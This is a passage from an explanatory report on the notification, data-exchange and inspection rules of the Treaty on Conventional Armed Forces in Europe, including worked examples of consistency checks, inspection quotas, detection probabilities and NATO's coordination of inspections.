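The members lowered the threshold for one region. In 1996 they redrew the flank zones, and in return Ukraine agreed to report changes of 5 per cent instead of 10 in the Odessa region. For a unit with 58 tanks, the reportable change fell from six to three. Russia agreed to provide the annual exchange data every six months for its original flank area and every three months for the town of Kushchevskaya. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) describes Kushchevskaya as the site of a maintenance depot. The rule on changes did not cover depots, which may explain why the members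 asked for more frequent data there instead of a lower threshold.

### Yearly totals of arrivals and departures

Each December, states also reported how much limited equipment had entered or left service with their armed forces (Section IX of the protocol) and how much had entered or left the area of application (Section X) over the previous 12 months. For example, a new tank delivered from a German factory to a German brigade fell only under Section IX, while an American tank moved from Texas to Bavaria fell under Section X.

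States reported the Section IX numbers by type, but only as national totals. Other members might learn that 120 T-72 tanks had left a state's service, but not which regiments had lost them. The total for departures included decommissioned equipment. The American government notes in its commentary on *Article IX* that states had to report decommissioning once a year through this section. If a state retired 100 old tanks in February and took fewer than a tenth from each unit, the others would not learn of it until December.

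Section X mattered most to states with forces both inside and outside the area, such as Russia, the United States and Canada. For equipment that had entered the area, the state said whether any of it had come as an organised unit. For equipment that had left and was still away, it gave the last reported location inside the area. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* points out a gap in this rule. Tanks that arrived in March and left in August should appear among both the arrivals and the departures, but they would have no reported location if the state had never been required to send a change notification about them.

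Equipment that left the area and came back within seven days did not have to appear in these totals. For example, a Russian battalion could cross the Ural River for a five-day exercise and return, and Russia would not have to report the move. The American commentary goes beyond the exemption's wording and also applies it to equipment that entered the area and left within seven days.

In 1991 the United States sent the F-117 stealth aircraft to the Paris air show for more than seven days. Because the F-117 was not on the treaty's list of aircraft types, the United States notified the other members that a new type had entered the treaty area. Later visits by the same type would need only an entry in the yearly totals.

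The table shows which messages would follow from some typical events.

| Event | Message during the year | Entry in the yearly totals |
|---|---|---|
| A brigade with 58 tanks receives 5 from a factory in its own country | None | Entry into service |
| The same brigade receives 6 | New holding, within five days | Entry into service |
| An American brigade arrives from Texas to stay | Reorganisation, 42 days ahead | Entry into the area, as an organised unit |
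| A Russian regiment permanently sends 20 of its 90 tanks to Siberia | New holding, within five days | Exit from the area, with last reported location |
| A battalion leaves the area for an exercise and returns on the sixth day | None | None |

A state's holdings in one year, plus arrivals and minus departures, should have equalled its holdings the next year, so the other members could check the figures. However, the Section X totals left out equipment belonging to internal security forces, and according to the American commentary, the totals were never meant as a detailed account.

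### Why the messages did not follow individual vehicles

The record numbers in the returns identified only units and sites, as the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on the Format* explains. If a state moved six tanks between two brigades that had 58 each, it reported 52 for one and 64 for the other. Readers could guess that the same six tanks accounted for both changes, but neither message confirmed this. If the state moved only five tanks, it sent no message.

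Sales between members were also subject to thresholds. The seller's unit and the buyer's unit each had its own, so a delivery could cross one, both or neither. Some transfers between members went unreported altogether. Specialists had worked out ways to tag every weapon limited by the treaty, but the negotiators did not adopt them.

Helicopters that a state disarmed to take them out of the count were an exception. A state could reclassify a multi-purpose attack helicopter as a support helicopter by removing its guided-weapon equipment and then certifying the change. The manufacturer's serial number had to be permanently stamped into a main part of the airframe. Within seven days of the certification, the state sent the others the helicopter's type, serial number and receiving unit, and the dates of the work. Any member then had 30 days to report an ambiguity. If one did, the helicopter still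 counted as an attack helicopter until the members resolved the matter.

In 1996 Russia also promised matching notices for transfers of equipment that the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals before signing the treaty. Whenever Russia transferred any of it to another member inside the treaty area, it would notify the other members, and the recipient would send an equivalent notice. The other members could then compare the two, whereas the 10 per cent rule did not provide such pairs.

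### Standard formats and the number of messages

Under the protocol, the Joint Consultative Group had to list every notification the treaty required, and draw up standard formats where it thought them necessary, before the treaty entered into force. As with the charts, it could change them later without a formal amendment. The delegates worked on the list during the group's first year, while also dealing with disputes over the first data. In 1991 they were also discussing how quickly and in how much detail a state should report an aircraft destroyed by accident.

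The *Final Document* refers to reports of 10 per cent changes by the format code "F21", so there were at least 21 formats if the group numbered them in one sequence. The formats had to cover much more than changes in holdings, because states also had to notify each other about planned inspections, the destruction of surplus weapons and new types of equipment. A state that transferred tanks or infantry fighting vehicles from its army to its internal security forces had to report the number of each type.

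The 1996 conference decided that in the December exchange each state would also give the others an updated list of its inspectors and transport crews, the clearance numbers for its aircraft, its inspection quota and its official holidays for the coming year. The members also agreed to try to supply their annual data on diskette, but the written version remained the official one. The American complaint in 2008 that Belarus had sent only an electronic file was based on this rule. The conference also asked the Joint Consultative Group to review the notification formats, which were then about five years old.

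The *Final Document* lists more than 2,500 inspections and 58,000 reduced pieces of equipment, but it gives no figure for notifications. NATO stored notifications in its VERITY database, along with returns and inspection reports. The number of notifications must have varied greatly from year to year, since one decision could require many. When a state disbanded a division with three brigades, for example, it had to announce the reorganisation and then report a new holding for every unit that received a large enough share of the division's tanks.

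The five-day limit was demanding because a defence ministry had to know what every brigade held at any moment, what it had held on 1 January, and whether a delivery this week took the total past the threshold. Wallner, who reviewed the record up to 1996, writes that some required notifications never came, some states missed the deadline for the annual exchange, and some of the data were inconsistent. In most cases he blames overburdened bureaucracies or the difficulty of getting information out of crisis areas. He adds that most of the information proved correct when inspectors checked it on site.

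### What the 1999 agreement would have changed

On 19 November 1999, in Istanbul, the members signed an agreement to adapt the treaty to a Europe without the Warsaw Pact. It never entered into force, so the 1990 notification rules, with the 1996 additions, stayed in place. NATO governments did not ratify the agreement because of a dispute over Russian troops in other countries. Russia argued that it had taken all the necessary steps to withdraw them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

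The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) replaced the ceilings for the two groups with two limits for each country. The national ceiling covered the country's own equipment throughout the area, and the territorial ceiling covered all tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery on its soil, including those of foreign forces. Because a brigade's location now mattered, even for a few weeks, the agreement required states to report movements they had not needed to report before.

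| Subject | Rules of 1990 | Agreement of 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground equipment crossing a country on its way elsewhere | No report if it was passing through the whole area and stayed seven days or less; no separate notice for crossings between places inside the area | Notification required; up to 42 days in transit, and no more than 21 in one country |
| Ground equipment on a United Nations or OSCE peace operation | No special rule | Exempt from the host's territorial ceiling, but subject to notification |
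| Change in a country's national ceiling | No national ceilings of this kind; each group agreed on its members' maximum holdings | Notice to all members at least 90 days ahead |

If a French brigade had driven through Germany to an exercise in Poland, France would have had nothing to report under Section VIII of the 1990 rules, because the brigade would have kept its structure and its tanks. Under the 1999 agreement, the members would have received notice of the transit. Any of them could then have asked for clarification in the Joint Consultative Group, and the states involved would have had seven days to answer.

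To raise its national ceiling, a state would have had to announce the increase, and one or more other states would have had to consent to it and announce an equal cut in their own ceilings. Over five years, a state could have raised its tank ceiling by 40 tanks or 20 per cent, whichever was greater, up to a maximum of 150. A country with a ceiling of 400 could therefore have added 80 tanks, while one with a ceiling of 1,000 could have added 150 instead of 200. A larger increase would have needed the consent of every member, and a single objection within 60 days would have blocked it.

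The agreement also dealt with weapons that no government controlled. In 1996 the members had expressed concern about equipment "unaccounted for and uncontrolled" in parts of the treaty area. The consolidated text in the Dutch government's Tractatenblad, *Verdrag inzake Conventionele Strijdkrachten in Europa* (2001), requires a member state to account for and control every limited item in the area. If a state could not do so, any other member could raise the matter, and the state still had to meet its obligations, including the duty to report.

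## How could other states tell whether a return was true?

Other governments could first check a return for consistency. The charts list the same equipment several times, so a state that falsified one figure had to adjust others to match. Inspectors could then count the equipment at some of the listed units. Neither method was likely to find equipment that a state had left out of every chart and kept away from its declared sites. To find such equipment, members relied on satellites, other intelligence and a limited right to inspect elsewhere.

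### Checks on paper

Readers could first check the return's arithmetic. A division's total in Chart III should equal the sum of its units' holdings, and the figures for the whole force should match the national totals in Chart II. Chart V lists the equipment again by site. If the invented 4th Armoured Brigade is listed with 88 tanks in Chart III but only 80 at Aldern in Chart V, the other eight should appear at another site under the brigade's record number, or one of the charts is wrong.

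Record numbers also let other states compare returns from one year to the next. If number 0214 disappeared from a return, the other members should already have received notice of a reorganisation, and the brigade's 88 tanks should have appeared in other units or in the yearly totals of departures. *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Houser, 1990), a study for the US Department of Energy written before the treaty was signed, concluded that the United States would need a strong tracking system to keep an overall view of the equipment the treaty limited.

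The yearly totals made it possible to compare two returns with an equation:

H₁ = H₀ + S⁺ − S⁻ + A⁺ − A⁻

H₀ and H₁ are a state's holdings of one category in two successive December returns. S⁺ and S⁻ are the numbers that entered and left service during the year, and A⁺ and A⁻ are the numbers that entered and left the treaty area. States gave all these figures by type, so a reader could do the sum for each type. The table shows these sums for the invented state's tanks.

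| | Leopard 1 | Leopard 2 | All tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings on 1 January 1994 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Entered service | +0 | +40 | +40 |
| Left service | −90 | −0 | −90 |
| Entered the area | +0 | +20 | +20 |
| Left the area | −10 | −0 | −10 |
| Expected on 1 January 1995 | 200 | 760 | 960 |
| Declared for 1 January 1995 | 200 | 775 | 975 |

The Leopard 1 figures balance, but the state has declared 15 more Leopard 2 tanks than expected. The different reporting dates could explain this. States declared their holdings as of 1 January, but the yearly totals they handed over on 15 December covered the 12 months before that date. If the factory delivered 15 tanks on 20 December 1994, the state would include them in its holdings for 1 January 1995 but not in its arrivals until the following December. The gap should then reappear a year later with the opposite sign. If it did not, the other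 members would have good reason to raise the 15 tanks in the Joint Consultative Group.

The wording of the yearly totals could also produce a gap. States reported all equipment that had entered the area during the year, but only the departing equipment that was still away. If 20 tanks left for a range in Canada in March and came home in October, the state would list 20 arrivals and no departures on a literal reading, so the equation would predict 20 tanks too many.

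Conversions caused a similar problem. If a state turned 100 MT-LB troop carriers into look-alikes, its holdings of armoured combat vehicles fell by 100 although no vehicle had left the army. A reader had to look for those 100 in the look-alike column.

A sale between two members should have appeared in both returns. If one member sold 50 T-72 tanks, the seller's departures from service and the buyer's arrivals should each have included 50 T-72s. But neither state had to name its partner in these totals. If the seller had also scrapped 70 T-72s that year, it would have reported 120 departures, and other states could not have picked out the 50 it sold. The two entries could also fall in different years, because the tanks might spend months as export stock between leaving one army and joining the other.

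The check was more useful when applied to all the members together. If no factory was still building a type of tank, the members' total arrivals could not exceed their total departures unless some tanks had come from export stock, other organisations or outside the treaty area.

None of these checks could expose a consistent falsehood. If a state had left the same 50 tanks out of every return since 1990, all its sums would still balance, and other states could find the omission only by going there and counting.

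### Counting at a declared site

Few European governments had much experience of inspections. Under the 1986 Stockholm Document, an agreement on announcing military exercises, no state had to accept more than three a year. *New National Verification Agencies*, a chapter of the US On-Site Inspection Agency's history of its work under the treaty, describes how the members built up staffs for the much larger task. Germany's verification centre had 65 officers and non-commissioned officers in the autumn of 1990 and 400 two years later. France and Britain each had about 100 people. Belgium's smaller unit led the country's inspections abroad and compiled the data on Belgium's own forces.

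Under the treaty's Protocol on Inspection, as printed by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the inspecting state gave at least 36 hours' notice. It named the point of entry for its team of up to nine people, but not the site it wanted to see. The team named the site between one and 16 hours after arrival. The host then had to get the team there within nine hours, or 15 in difficult terrain.

If the notice arrived at 08:00 on a Monday, the team could land at 20:00 on Tuesday, choose Aldern at 21:00 and be at the barracks by 06:00 on Wednesday. The host would have 46 hours' warning of an inspection but only nine hours' warning of the place. The host could narrow the possibilities, though, because Chart V shows which sites each point of entry serves.

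At the site, the hosts gave the inspectors a diagram showing which areas belonged to which unit. The inspectors had half an hour to choose one object of verification. The hosts then briefed them, for no more than an hour, on what was there that day. The hosts had to explain any difference from the latest return or change notification. They had to say where missing equipment was, and where extra equipment had come from, when it had left and arrived, and how long it would stay.

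Suppose the return lists 88 tanks for the 4th Armoured Brigade, but the hosts report 102 and say that 14 are visiting from a brigade elsewhere. The inspectors count 102. Because the extra tanks exceed 15 per cent of the declared number (13.2 for this brigade), the team may go next to the site they supposedly came from. If the explanation is true, it should find 14 fewer tanks there than the return lists. The same rule let a team follow missing equipment to its temporary location. For smaller differences, the team could still choose any other declared site served by the same point of entry, but the other site involved might not be among them.

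A state could also try to hide tanks from inspectors by moving them between regiments. The protocol therefore required each state to account for the total holdings of any formation above brigade level if another member asked. A state that moved ten tanks from one regiment to another in the same division would still have to show where all the division's tanks were.

Inspectors could enter any building or area where equipment limited by the treaty, or look-alikes, were normally present. The hosts could keep them out of buildings whose entrances were no more than two metres wide, which is too narrow for a tank. The hosts could also cover sensitive items, but had to say whether the cover hid anything the treaty required them to count. If the hosts described a vehicle as a look-alike, the inspectors could have its doors or hatches opened to check from outside that it could not carry an infantry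 squad.

Before leaving, the team wrote a report in a standard format, listing the number and type of all relevant items it had seen. The hosts could add comments and normally had an hour to countersign. The report also recorded any question the two sides could not settle on the spot, along with the explanations and any photographs. The inspecting state could pass the report on to other members, so allies could pool their results.

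### Equipment outside the declared sites

A count at Aldern could show that the brigade had more tanks than its government had declared, but not that a second brigade was hidden in a forest 200 kilometres away. In earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, the United States had relied heavily on satellites and other remote sensors to find undeclared equipment. *Conventional Forces in Europe* (Page, 1990), a paper for the US Army War College, argues that these were no longer enough on their own as weapons became smaller and more mobile. There were also far more items to watch, tens of thousands instead of thousands.

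Koulik and Kokoski judged that the best American and Soviet satellites could identify every kind of equipment the treaty limited. They thought the satellites could count the equipment at a particular place when other evidence had raised suspicion, but did not expect them to keep track of all of it. Commercial satellite images could show barracks and new construction, but rarely individual vehicles. Most members therefore had much less information of their own than the two largest powers. Aerial inspections would have helped them, but the treaty left the number and rules of these inspections to later negotiations.

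If a government suspected that a state was hiding equipment, it could ask for a challenge inspection. Its team specified an area of up to 65 square kilometres, no more than 16 kilometres across, and could name particular buildings it wanted to see. The host had two hours to answer. It could refuse, which it could not do with an ordinary inspection, but it then had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no equipment limited by the treaty.

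A refusal did not count against the host's quota, and the team could choose another area or a declared site instead. A state could therefore refuse an inspection to hide something, but doing so drew attention to the area. Other governments could then watch it by satellite to see whether any vehicles left.

### Quotas and the incentive to list fewer objects

The table lists the quotas that the Protocol on Inspection sets for each period and applies them to a state with 1,000 objects. The dates are counted from July 1992, when the treaty provisionally took effect.

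| Period | Dates | Inspections, as a share of objects | Of these, challenge inspections | State with 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | July to November 1992 | 20% | up to 15% | 200, including up to 30 challenges |
| Reduction period | November 1992 to November 1995 | 10% a year | up to 15% | 100 a year, including up to 15 challenges |
| Next 120 days | November 1995 to March 1996 | 20% | up to 15% | 200, including up to 30 challenges |
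| All later years | From March 1996 | 15% a year | up to 23% | 150 a year, including up to 34 challenges |

By March 1996, this state would have had to accept up to 700 inspections, plus visits to watch the destruction of weapons, which the quotas did not cover. Every member had to accept at least one inspection a year of its own objects, however few it had, but did not have to accept more than half of its yearly quota from any one country.

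The negotiators had argued at length over how to set inspection quotas. According to Koulik and Kokoski, NATO wanted to base them on a country's area and the amount of equipment in it, while the Warsaw Pact wanted to count units, storage sites and training camps. Eastern delegates complained that NATO's formula would give the West 900 days of inspection a year and the East only 400. NATO officials replied that the Eastern formula would favour states that kept large arsenals at a few sites.

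The final rule was close to the Eastern proposal, but it required the West to accept more inspections than the East. In February 1991 the NATO members declared 1,899 objects and the Eastern members 1,507. Inspections in the first 120 days were set at 20 per cent of these totals, so the West had to accept about 380 and the East about 301. Germany alone, with 470 objects, had to accept 94.

The rule gave every government a reason to list fewer objects. Removing 50 from a list of 1,000 meant ten fewer inspections in each 120-day period and five fewer in each year of reductions. A state could shorten its list honestly by disbanding units, or by using the 15-kilometre rule to count a battalion as part of its brigade. It could also leave units out. One of the treaty's early disputes was over a fall in the number of Soviet objects.

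Merging objects hid less than one might expect from the numbers, because inspectors who chose an object could visit every separate place in that country where its equipment was permanently stationed, all in the same inspection. If Morsten had been close enough to Aldern to count as part of the brigade, a single inspection would have covered both barracks instead of only one, but the team would still have had only nine people and 48 hours.

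Leaving a unit out entirely was riskier, because a satellite might photograph its tanks.

Members of the same group could also use up each other's quotas. Each state could inspect each ally up to five times a year, and these visits counted against the ally's quota, though the treaty forbids members to inspect their allies in order to evade verification. In a year of reductions, the six Eastern states could have made at most about 85 such inspections, more than half of the Eastern quota of 151. Koulik and Kokoski calculate a maximum of 150, which is too high for those years because no state had to accept more inspections than its own quota. Hungary, with 58 objects, would have had to accept only about six, and applying this limit to each country gives the figure of 85.

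### The chance of finding a false entry

Inspectors could visit only a fraction of the objects, so a false entry had a good chance of escaping them in any one period. Suppose a state lists 1,000 objects, five of the entries are false, and inspectors choose 200 objects at random. The chance that they miss one particular false entry is 800 in 1,000. If they miss it, 799 of the other 999 objects are also uninspected, so the chance of missing the next one is 799 in 999, and so on:

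P(miss all five) = 800/1000 × 799/999 × 798/998 × 797/997 × 796/996 ≈ 0.33

The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 67 per cent, if every inspection of a false entry exposes it.

Koulik and Kokoski use a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)ˣ, where p is the share of objects with excess equipment and x is the number of inspections. It gives a lower result for this example, 63 per cent, because it allows inspectors to pick the same object twice. The table compares the two methods for 200 inspections of 1,000 objects.

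| False entries | Share of objects | Exact chance of finding at least one | SIPRI formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 67% | 63% |
| 10 | 1% | 89% | 87% |
| 20 | 2% | 99% | 98% |

The protection this gave depends on how many tanks a state could hide behind each false entry. A state that hid 12 at each of five units would gain 60, fewer than the 88 in the invented 4th Armoured Brigade, and would have a one-in-three chance of going undetected for the first 120 days. To hide a division of 232 tanks at 12 per unit, it would need 20 false entries and would almost certainly be caught. It could hide more tanks at each of fewer units, but they would be easier to see from above. Koulik and Kokoski make the same point about a state that exceeds its limits by 10 per cent and keeps all the excess at 1 per cent of its objects, each of which would then have about ten times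 its normal allowance.

If the same five entries stayed false and inspectors drew a new random sample in each period, the chance of finding at least one of them would rise to about 98 per cent by March 1996.

Other assumptions in the calculation may overstate the chance of detection. If one inspection in four failed to expose a false entry, perhaps because the hosts had a plausible story about visiting tanks, the chance in the first 120 days would fall from 67 to 56 per cent. If the members used 30 of the 200 inspections for challenges, leaving 170 for declared sites, the chance would be 61 per cent.

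The calculation also supports part of NATO's objection to counting objects. Two states could each have 1,000 tanks, one in ten regiments of 100 and the other in 50 battalions of 20. Inspectors visiting 20 per cent of the units would go to two regiments in one state and ten battalions in the other, and would see 200 tanks in each state. But if a tenth of each state's entries were false, they would have a 20 per cent chance of finding the one false regiment and a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five false battalions.

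Governments could choose inspection sites at random or use intelligence, such as a suspicious satellite photograph, to send a team straight to a site. Using intelligence would be far more efficient if it was reliable. Koulik and Kokoski recommend using both methods, because intelligence can be wrong and a random sample also covers places that no one suspects. Governments could then use the results of the random visits to judge how reliable their intelligence was.

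Strait and Sicherman (2008), in *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, asked how many inspections NATO should seek, whereas Koulik and Kokoski started with the number of inspections and calculated the chance of detection. The study, from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was written before the treaty was signed, and 2008 is only the year of its catalogue entry. It identified the policy decisions that would determine the answer. NATO had to decide how large a violation mattered militarily and how sure it wanted to be of finding one. It also had to weigh better verification against the intrusion of more inspections, and decide how far its members would rely on one another's inspections.

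In the earlier example, inspectors would need to visit about 450 objects to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of five false entries among 1,000. About 260 visits would be enough if the alliance cared only about violations involving ten or more entries. The negotiated figure of 200 falls short of both, though later rounds made up some of the difference. A government that trusted only its own inspectors could make no more than half of the 200 visits, which would cut its chance of finding at least one of the five from 67 to 41 per cent.

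Strait and Sicherman also include the risk of falsely accusing the other side, which Koulik and Kokoski's table leaves out. An honest return could look wrong on the day of a visit because tanks were on exercise, under repair or in transit between units. If one honest entry in 50 looked wrong for such reasons, inspectors visiting 200 objects would find four of these discrepancies on average and would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one.

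## How did the two alliances work with each other's returns?

Every state handed its return directly to all the others, including its allies. The treaty gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact no role in this exchange and referred only to two groups of states. The members of each group had to agree among themselves how to divide the ceilings and the inspections. NATO's members set up a committee, a small staff and a database for this work. The Eastern members' alliance had dissolved by the time inspections began, and in 1993 NATO started to open its own arrangements to the Eastern states.

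### National shares under a group ceiling

The treaty limited each group of states to 20,000 tanks, but only the individual states were parties to it. According to the American government's commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*, if one member had taken its group over the ceiling, all the members might have been liable, with no clear way to tell which was responsible. The national maximums that each group's members agreed on at signature solved this problem by making each state responsible only for its own maximum.

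In the Eastern group, the Soviet Union had the largest share of tanks, at 13,150, followed by Poland at 1,730. In the West, Germany's share was 4,166 and the United States' was 4,006, while Iceland and Luxembourg had zero in every category. The table adds up the shares of November 1990 and compares them with the holdings that states declared in November 1995, at the end of the reductions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Changes in Europe Influence CFE Treaty Implementation* gives the 1995 figures.

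| Category | Ceiling for each group | Western shares, 1990 | Eastern shares, 1990 | Western holdings, 1995 | Eastern holdings, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 19,142 | 20,000 | 14,156 | 19,061 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 29,822 | 30,000 | 22,585 | 28,764 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 18,286 | 20,000 | 14,869 | 18,455 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 6,662 | 6,800 | 4,301 | 5,873 |
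| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,283 | 1,466 |

The Eastern members had divided their whole allowance among themselves, and in 1995 they were only 939 tanks below the group's limit. If their returns had together left out 1,000 tanks, the group would have been over that limit. The Western group would have been over its limit only if its returns had left out nearly 6,000.

A state could exceed its own maximum even when its group was well below its ceiling. If Germany had kept its 1990 maximum of 4,166 tanks and declared 4,200 in November 1995, it would have been 34 over. It could not simply use what its allies had left unused. To raise its maximum, a state had to give all the parties 90 days' notice, and if the increase would have taken its group's combined maximums over a ceiling, another member had to lower its own to make room. The Western members had left 858 tanks unassigned,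 so one of them could have claimed some of these without an ally lowering its maximum, as long as the regional limits allowed it.

States also had to notify their maximum holdings by region, 90 days before the reductions ended, so that the others could identify who was responsible if a region went over its limit. But they did not have to notify their share of the equipment allowed in active units. To check the limit of 16,500 tanks in active units, others had to add up the returns of a whole group. If the sixteen Western states had kept 17,000 tanks in active units, each could still have been within its own maximum, and they would have had to settle among themselves which of them moved tanks into storage.

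In *When the Past Meets the Future*, Zellner and Dunay (1998) write that the Western members divided up the obligations relatively easily, while the Eastern members fought "lively battles" over them, first within the Warsaw Pact and later among the Soviet successor states.

### How NATO divided the inspections

NATO's governments created the Verification Coordinating Committee in May 1990, six months before they signed the treaty. According to NATO's *Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC)* (2022), its original task was to "oversee cooperation in inspection co-ordination and data management". Two representatives from each of the 16 allies usually met once a month and decided by consensus. In 1993 NATO described it as the only NATO committee made up of officials from both foreign and defence ministries. Leo Verbruggen, a retired Dutch naval captain, was the first to lead its small professional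 staff. The right to inspect still belonged to individual states, so the committee could plan inspections but had no powers under the treaty to carry them out.

Much of its early work was scheduling. A country did not have to receive more than two inspection teams at once, or more than 2 per cent of the inspections due in that period if that number was larger. No more than two teams could be in any one Soviet military district at the same time, and no more than one at any site. If sixteen governments had picked their own dates, some of their teams would have had to wait or go home.

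According to the Federation of American Scientists' *NATO's VCC*, the committee adopted a plan by Colonel John Reppert of the US On-Site Inspection Agency. The plan was a grid with the Eastern countries and the Soviet military districts on one side and three-day periods on the other. Each ally signed up for a place and a period, and the staff then compared the requests. Resolving the clashes took a lot of negotiating, because most allies wanted to inspect Russia, somewhat fewer wanted Ukraine, and there was much less interest in the other countries.

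The schedule would have been tight for the Soviet Union. In November 1990 it declared about 900 objects of verification, which meant a quota of about 180 inspections in the first 120 days. Two per cent of 180 is 3.6, and the American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, argues for rounding up, which gives four teams at a time. Four teams could carry out 160 inspections in the 40 three-day periods available. To use the whole quota, some teams would have had to finish early and go straight to another site. The problem had eased by July 1992, when each Soviet successor state could receive two teams of its own.

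The treaty let each group decide how many inspections each of its members could make. The negotiators had failed to agree on how to calculate a group's total, and the Federation of American Scientists' commentary calls this ambiguity deliberate. NATO's members notified quotas that added up to more than the Eastern states had to accept. This was harmless because inspections would stop once the Eastern states had received their full number, and it let the allies reassign visits. The Soviet Union notified only half of the Eastern group's total, although it had about 60 per cent of the group's objects. The commentary connects this with the 50 per cent cap on inspections from any one country.

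*RFG and Readout of VCC and VCC Experts Meeting* (2007), a cable to Washington from the US Mission to NATO, shows that the committee was still sharing out inspections that December. For inspections of countries other than Russia, the chair proposed giving one to each ally and the remaining eight to a list of nine allies, then realised that this left them one inspection short. The allies agreed to drop Romania from the list because an earlier agreement entitled it to the fewest inspections. They then bid for some extra inspections in the flank region and in Ukraine.

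### Whether allies checked one another's returns

Each ally compiled and sent its own return. Belgium's verification agency, for example, sent the Belgian figures to all the other parties, according to FAS. Necil Nedimoglu, who later headed the committee's staff, told a group of United Nations experts in 1994 that the committee divided the quotas, coordinated inspections, kept the common database, supported training and helped the allies collate and assess compliance data. He did not mention allies reviewing one another's figures before the December exchange, though they may have done so informally.

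Allies tried to agree on what the rules meant. NATO ran courses to give its inspectors a "common approach", and in 2007 the committee's experts were drafting a paper on what counted as an inspection site. The US Mission to NATO objected to a Romanian proposal because it seemed to let the host's diagram define the site, whereas the treaty required the diagram to match the site. Read that way, the proposal would have let a host keep inspectors out of a shed by leaving it off the diagram. Romania accepted the earlier wording.

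The Western members seem to have made little use of their right to inspect one another. NATO's scheduling grid covered only Eastern countries, and the inspections that the United States obtained under the treaty at the 2007 meeting were all in Azerbaijan, Ukraine and Russia. It was therefore mostly up to Eastern inspectors to find any mistakes in NATO members' returns.

The Eastern members did inspect one another, and each of these visits left NATO with one inspection fewer.

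### Guest inspectors from the East

During the first year of inspections, Belgium, the Netherlands, Britain and Germany pressed the other allies to train inspectors together with the Eastern states, form joint teams and share data. In January 1993 the committee invited the heads of the Eastern verification agencies to NATO headquarters and offered their inspectors places on NATO teams, and the agencies accepted. A NATO country led each of these teams, and the visit counted as that country's inspection.

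The members did not have to change the treaty, because the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), a British legal text, already allowed a team to include inspectors from other member states. Every inspector had to be on a list that their government had given to the other governments. Any state could have a name removed from any list, so a host could have kept out a particular inspector.

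Brigadier General Heinz Loquai, head of the German verification centre, recalled that the inspected countries, especially those of the former Warsaw Pact, found it hard at first to understand why guests came along on inspections. Germany nevertheless opened more than half of its inspections to guests.

The counts of joint inspections differ. The Federation of American Scientists reports 83 NATO-led multinational teams in Eastern Europe from the start of 1993 to June 1994. In September 1994, NATO reported almost 200 inspections by joint teams over the previous 18 months. NATO counted inspections rather than teams and included forces in all 30 countries. A team could stay up to ten days and visit several sites, so 83 teams could have reached 200 with two or three inspections each.

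Late in 1993 a few Eastern states offered places on their teams in return. The allies discussed this at length before the committee announced, in June 1994, that Western inspectors could join Eastern-led teams inspecting other Eastern states. Americans, French, Dutch and Belgians took part in many of these inspections in 1994 and 1995. Their governments could now see some of the sites that Eastern states had chosen to check in one another's returns, and did not need a quota of their own to do so.

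NATO also trained 80 Eastern inspectors at its school in Oberammergau in 1993 and 1994. Others attended a Belgian course on monitoring the destruction of weapons, and taught part of it by explaining the methods their countries used.

### Opening the VERITY database

NATO's database, VERITY, held the allies' yearly data on their forces, information from their inspection reports, and the results of inspections where they had watched other states destroy weapons. It also had electronic mail and was available day and night. It had no legal status, so it did not replace the written returns, but most allied agencies used it to prepare inspections and follow the reductions.

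In November 1993 NATO offered access to all 14 Eastern members. Twelve accepted, but Armenia and Azerbaijan, then at war with each other, did not. NATO trained the agencies' data managers in Brussels, and the wider system began operating in March 1994 with 28 of the treaty's 30 members. These members could use it to follow the annual exchange, notifications that a state was about to destroy equipment, and the time, place and type of each inspection. By the middle of 1994 the system had inspection reports from all the NATO countries, the Eastern European countries and all but two of the former Soviet republics, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

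A government could find out much more when allies shared their inspection reports. In the earlier example of 1,000 objects with five false entries, a government that made 20 of the 200 random visits would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a false entry from its own reports alone, and a 67 per cent chance with all 200 reports. Small countries with few inspections gained the most, although they had to trust what other countries' inspectors reported.

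The Eastern states do not seem to have had a shared committee, staff or database after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Zellner and Dunay describe their group as a "fictitious unity". Its members still had to agree on how to divide the inspections and the ceilings, as the Soviet successor states did for the ceilings at Tashkent. Each country had its own verification office. Russia's was the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the Soviet government had set up for an earlier treaty on nuclear missiles. From 1992 the heads of these agencies met their Western counterparts at seminars NATO hosted in Brussels. They still had to take formal disputes to the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna.

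### How much of the checking was bloc against bloc?

Only the first few months of inspections resembled two blocs checking each other. NATO counted about 450 inspections between July and November 1992. Based on the February 1991 figures, the two groups together had to accept up to about 680 in this period, so members used roughly two-thirds of the inspections available. Some inspection teams were national and others multinational. Even then, each country submitted its own return, and each government judged the others' figures for itself.

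Joint teams soon made up a sizeable part of the total. By May 1996 the members had made more than 2,500 inspections, about 2,050 of them after the first 120 days. If those 2,050 had been spread evenly over the next 42 months, there would have been about 880 in any 18 months, and the joint teams' 200 would be a little under a quarter of that. Their real share was probably higher, because quotas doubled for four months from November 1995 and many inspections must have fallen in that period.

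When the former Warsaw Pact countries Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, they formally remained in the treaty's Eastern group. Zellner and Dunay cite a negotiator in Vienna who had called this prospect "a kind of political science fiction". When the committee held its tenth seminar in February 2000, NATO (2000) counted 19 allies and 11 partners among the treaty's 30 members. Poland could inspect Russia no more than five times a year because they belonged to the same group, but this limit did not apply when Germany inspected its ally Poland. The 1999 agreement would have ended the group structure, but it never entered into force.

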